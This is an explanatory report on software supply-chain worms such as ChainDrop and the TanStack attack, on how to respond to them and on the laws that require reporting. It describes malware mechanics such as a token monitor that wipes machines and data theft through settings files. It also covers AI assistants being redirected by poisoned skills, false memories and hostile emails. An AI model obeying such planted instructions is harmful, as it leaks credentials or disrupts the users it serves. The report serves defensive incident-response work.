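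Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody examines it in the meantime. If every company waited, fewer users would discover attacks by accident, but registries and security firms would still scan new releases immediately. Even so, a week without reported problems doesn't prove that a release is safe, because an implant may still be dormant.

### Urgent security patches

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, or one that an adaptive worm like Guan and colleagues' could soon exploit.

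The same waiting rule doesn't suit both ordinary updates and urgent security fixes, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one release in 100,000 is malicious and a three-day wait catches 90 per cent of those. Waiting then prevents about 0.9 infections per 100,000 updates, and it does little harm if the update only adds a feature. But if the update fixes a flaw that gives attackers a 1 per cent chance of breaking in during those three days, waiting would allow 1,000 break-ins per 100,000 updates. The benefit of waiting would have to be more than 1,000 times larger to justify delaying the urgent fix.

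Companies can therefore apply the waiting period to ordinary updates and exempt urgent ones, as GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, does. An attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix, so the company should confirm the flaw from an independent source, such as CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The company can then update only the affected package and try it first in a sandbox without real credentials. If that takes too long, it can turn off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the system from the internet until the fix is installed.

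### What attestation can and cannot prove

A company can refuse a release that has no provenance attestation if the package's earlier releases had one. But the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations, so a valid attestation should not exempt a package from the waiting period. An attestation also doesn't show whether the source code was safe, and it doesn't cover instructions that a skill downloads later or records that an assistant saves to memory.

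A company cannot make even these basic checks on many agent tools. In the study reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security could identify the source code's owner for 93 per cent of npm packages but only 70 per cent of MCP servers. If a tool runs on its publisher's computers, a company can pin the tool's description and require new approval when the description changes, but the publisher can still change the tool's code. The company still controls what it sends to the server, so it can withhold confidential data and give the server a credential that opens only one account.

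## Stopping an outbreak and cleaning up across borders

On 4 August 2026, the ChainDrop worm published 2,234 malicious versions of 444 npm packages in under four hours, about ten a minute, according to Smith's *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages*. With a worm this fast, a company has to know in advance what to do first, because one of the usual first steps can make the damage worse.

### Isolate first, then revoke

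The usual response to a stolen token is to revoke it at once. After the TanStack attack, the security firm Socket advised developers to replace all their secrets immediately, according to heise. On an infected machine, doing so could have triggered the worm's wiper. Analysts' accounts differ on which token triggers it, but Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) and *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by Infinum, a software company that analyzed the malware, both identify the stolen GitHub token. The worm's monitor used that token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds and wiped the home directory if GitHub rejected it.

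Disconnecting the machine first removes this danger. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that the monitor reacts to an error message from GitHub, which a disconnected machine can't receive. The malware also can't send out any more stolen data. Marinho advises leaving the machine switched on, because shutting it down erases evidence in its working memory. Responders then copy the evidence, remove the malware, and only then revoke the credentials.

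The protection lasts only while the machine is offline. If someone revokes the token and then reconnects a machine that still has the monitor, the monitor would receive the error message at its next check and go off. The same could happen on a second infected machine that nobody has found. A company should therefore look for every affected machine before it revokes anything.

Waiting to revoke a stolen token is risky because the token keeps working. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that ChainDrop could publish stolen GitHub tokens, lightly disguised, in public records of code changes, where other copies of the worm could collect and use them. If an attacker is already using a token, it may be reasonable to revoke it from a clean computer as soon as all the affected machines are offline, even if the clean-up isn't finished.

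Analysts disagree about how dangerous ChainDrop's monitor was. Marinho reports that the attacker supplied its instructions remotely, so nobody could know in advance whether it would wipe a machine. Unit 42's sample contained the monitor's installer, but nothing in the program ever started it. The two reports may describe different versions of the worm. Responders should assume that the monitor works, because losing a laptop's contents is much worse than disconnecting it for a few hours.

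In May, Infinum first messaged all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop programs on their own machines. It then scanned every company device through its central management system. It planned to isolate any infected machine, copy its disk and only then replace credentials. The scan found no infections, so Infinum never had to test the rest of the plan.

### The rest of the response

Isolating laptops does not stop an agent that runs on a provider's servers or shares its memory through the cloud. Even before anyone knows where the implant is, Matsuoka would turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, make shared storage read-only and revoke the agents' credentials. Revoking credentials this early is sensible when the cause is a false memory or a hostile email, because neither leaves behind a program that monitors the credentials. A package worm can leave one, so revocation should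 then wait until the machines are offline.

Next, responders preserve the evidence. Besides the usual logs, they need copies of the assistant's memory, settings, add-ons and startup instructions, and a hash of the exact model. According to Marinho, ChainDrop's monitor deleted itself after 24 hours, and one of its files recorded when it had started, which helps establish how long the machine was exposed. Investigators must also take care when examining an infected project, because opening it in VS Code or asking a coding agent to look at it could start the malware again.

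The company then withdraws the poisoned package, skill or document from its own systems, including private caches. Blocking the attackers' server helps less than it used to. Like the Tensorlake malware, ChainDrop looked up its server's address in an Ethereum smart contract. Unit 42 reports that the attackers registered a new address at 15:15 UTC on 4 August and were using it by 16:10. The worm reached the contract through about 60 public gateways. Few build servers have any reason to contact Ethereum, so a company could block the gateways too, but the worm could still send data out through GitHub.

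Once it is safe to replace credentials, Snyk and Marinho both advise starting with npm tokens, because the worm uses them to publish more infected packages, and then replacing GitHub, cloud and other credentials. Marinho stresses that the old token has to be revoked, since creating a new one may leave the old one working. Snyk also includes any secrets in Claude Code's saved session histories, which the worm also collected, so a password that a developer pasted into a chat weeks earlier may need changing.

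### Every place to rebuild

Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine that ran the malware, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. An AI assistant also stores instructions and data outside the laptop, so replacing the laptop does not remove them.

| Place | How to restore it | What can bring the infection back |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Known-good copies of the weights, adapters and text templates | A doctored adapter still in use elsewhere |
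| Memory | Rebuild from records of known origin, including summaries and search indexes | A summary based on a false record that someone has since deleted |
| Settings | Startup instructions and approval rules from a protected copy | A start-up command, or synchronisation with an infected agent |
| Add-ons | Reinstall skills, plugins and MCP servers from an approved list | A skill that downloads new instructions |
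| Editor tasks and project files | Check every branch and every copy of the project | A colleague's old copy |
| Packages | Empty the caches and install pinned versions | A poisoned version in a private cache |
| Credentials | Revoke the old ones and put new ones only on clean machines | One overlooked token |
| Backups | Restore from a copy that agents cannot change | A backup made after the infection |

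ChainDrop shows how missing one infected location can undo a cleanup. It added five files to a project's VS Code and Claude Code settings folders. Suppose a company rebuilds a developer's laptop, removes the malicious package and issues new tokens, but leaves the five files in the shared project. When the developer downloads the project to the clean laptop and opens it in VS Code, the editor runs the start-up task. The task launches the malware, which steals the new tokens even though the developer never reinstalled the original package. The malware can then infect every package those tokens can publish, and colleagues who install those packages are infected too.

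Matsuoka would keep rebuilt agents from synchronising with the others until all are clean, and restore their network and messaging access in stages. Before each stage, the company can test the agents with canaries, which are fake secrets or harmless files that should never be touched. Staff also need to look for unexpected package releases, new public repositories in the company's accounts, and any use of the old credentials. A week without any of these signs is good evidence against an active worm, but it does not rule out a dormant implant.

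### Registries and takedown times

A company can clean only its own systems, but a package registry such as npm can withdraw a package for everyone. The published times for the malicious TanStack packages suggest that withdrawal can take much longer than detection. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 malicious versions within six minutes. npm removed the files between 22:13 and 23:55 UTC, roughly three to four and a half hours after the first release.

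One of the affected packages normally has 12.7 million downloads a week, or about 1,260 a minute. That rate gives about 7,600 downloads in six minutes and 218,000 in the 173 minutes before npm began removing files. These figures include downloads of older, safe versions, so fewer people received the malware. But if installations were steady, removing the files after six minutes would have cut the number exposed by a factor of almost 30.

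| Case | How long it remained usable | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Package published by Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | About 1 hour | PyPI |
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | About 3 to 4.5 hours | npm |
| Tensorlake package, October 2026 | "Only a few hours" | Not given |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Not given |
| Drift tokens, August 2025 | 12 days from the first known theft | Salesloft and Salesforce |

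The Tensorlake figure comes from Cross (2026), *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*. Infinum's estimate for Mini Shai-Hulud as a whole is longer, with most infected versions disappearing within 12 to 36 hours.

Registries also have to help people whose accounts attackers have taken over. ChainDrop began with the npm account of Jared Wray, who maintains some of the affected packages. When OpenSourceMalware published its report, he had not regained access and could not get an answer from GitHub or npm.

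GitHub faces a harder choice than npm in attacks like these. If GitHub cancelled every token it knew was stolen, the monitors would receive the same error as when a victim revokes a token, and could wipe any infected machine still online. Cancelling the npm tokens would stop the worm from using them to publish, and would not set off a monitor that watches only GitHub.

### AI providers, cloud hosts and national teams

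When a vulnerability is on an AI provider's own servers, the provider can fix it for all users at once, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak. While investigating, a provider could also switch off a connector or stop an assistant from saving new memories. Providers cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a two-stage shut-off. The worm infected two employees' devices and stole some credentials from code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to sign a fake version of ChatGPT. OpenAI first worked with platform companies to stop new Mac software signed with the old certificate from passing Apple's notarisation check, so macOS would block a fake app by default. It scheduled full revocation for 12 June, a month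 later, because revoking the certificate could also block genuine older apps. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates and said it would revoke the old certificate sooner if it did.

Cloud hosts can suspend an attacker's server, copy a victim's disk for investigators and disable infected repositories. ChainDrop's servers were behind Cloudflare, where many unrelated sites share the same internet addresses, so Unit 42 advises companies to block the domain name instead of the address. Cloudflare could cut off a single customer without affecting the others.

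National response teams mostly warn people and pass information to other countries. Unit 42 saw ChainDrop traffic from victims on four continents within about 19 hours of the new server address becoming active. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) two days after the worm appeared. The advisory listed file hashes and server addresses to search for, and advised organisations to rebuild affected systems and replace credentials. It did not warn about the token monitor, so a reader who replaced credentials before rebuilding could have triggered it.

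By December 2026, job cuts had depleted CISA, the US counterpart, and it had been without a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). This also affects other countries, because CISA funds the CVE catalogue of numbered software flaws and shares warnings with foreign teams. The cuts alone don't prove that CISA was slow in any of these attacks, and it published guidance on AI hacking tools. But during a fast outbreak, a smaller staff can contact fewer victims and check fewer reports.

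### Reporting laws and their deadlines

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software or connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the products' security. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw or incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller report for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The national team normally passes them to other EU countries where the product is sold. The maker must also inform affected users.

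NIS2, an EU directive that member states apply through national laws, covers the organisations that suffer an attack. Several other laws can apply to the same incident.

| Law | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | 24 hours |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mainly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud services | 24 hours |
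| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for leaked personal data | 72 hours |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, for serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| Securities rules (US) | Companies listed on US exchanges | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| Critical-infrastructure reporting law of 2022 (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect |

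The AI Act also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems, and most mail and coding assistants would fall outside the category anyway. In the US, CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the 2022 law into effect. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

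Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is too long to stop a package worm like ChainDrop. Reports can still help victims in other countries find and clean up the infection if the authorities pass on the details quickly.

### Poisoned skills and memories without a number

None of the European laws requires an attack to have a CVE number, but they do not cover every poisoned skill or memory.

If attackers put a malicious skill into a company's official product, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably apply, because its definition of a severe incident includes one that can introduce malicious code into users' systems. It is less clear whether a skill made only of English instructions counts as code. The Act relies on the maker to report. A criminal who uploads a skill to a free marketplace won't do so, and the marketplace may not count as the maker. The company behind the assistant might have to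 report if the skill exploited a flaw in its product, but not if the assistant was working as designed when it followed the skill.

Whether a false memory must be reported depends more on its consequences than on how it was planted. If one made a hospital's assistant shut down servers, NIS2 would probably require a report because of the disruption. If it leaked patients' details, the GDPR would apply as well. But if false bank details led a small furniture company to pay a thief, the company might have no duty to report under any of these laws. A false memory that staff find before it causes harm is also less likely to meet the reporting thresholds.

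Identification numbers still help with the clean-up. According to Snyk, the TanStack attack received a CVE number, and an infected Mistral package received a number in a separate database of malicious packages. Security tools in any country can use such entries to search for the same versions. A useful warning about a false memory would have to identify the document or website the memory came from.

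### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks on AI's risks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

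Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas about what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that it could be used if an autonomous agent entered computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. A skill that quietly steals passwords would probably not fit Chan's description, and would probably fit Triolo's only if an agent then used those passwords to break into a computer system.

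Triolo also said both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The channel would be easier to use for accidents than for suspected spying, because a government is unlikely to warn its rival about its own operation. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
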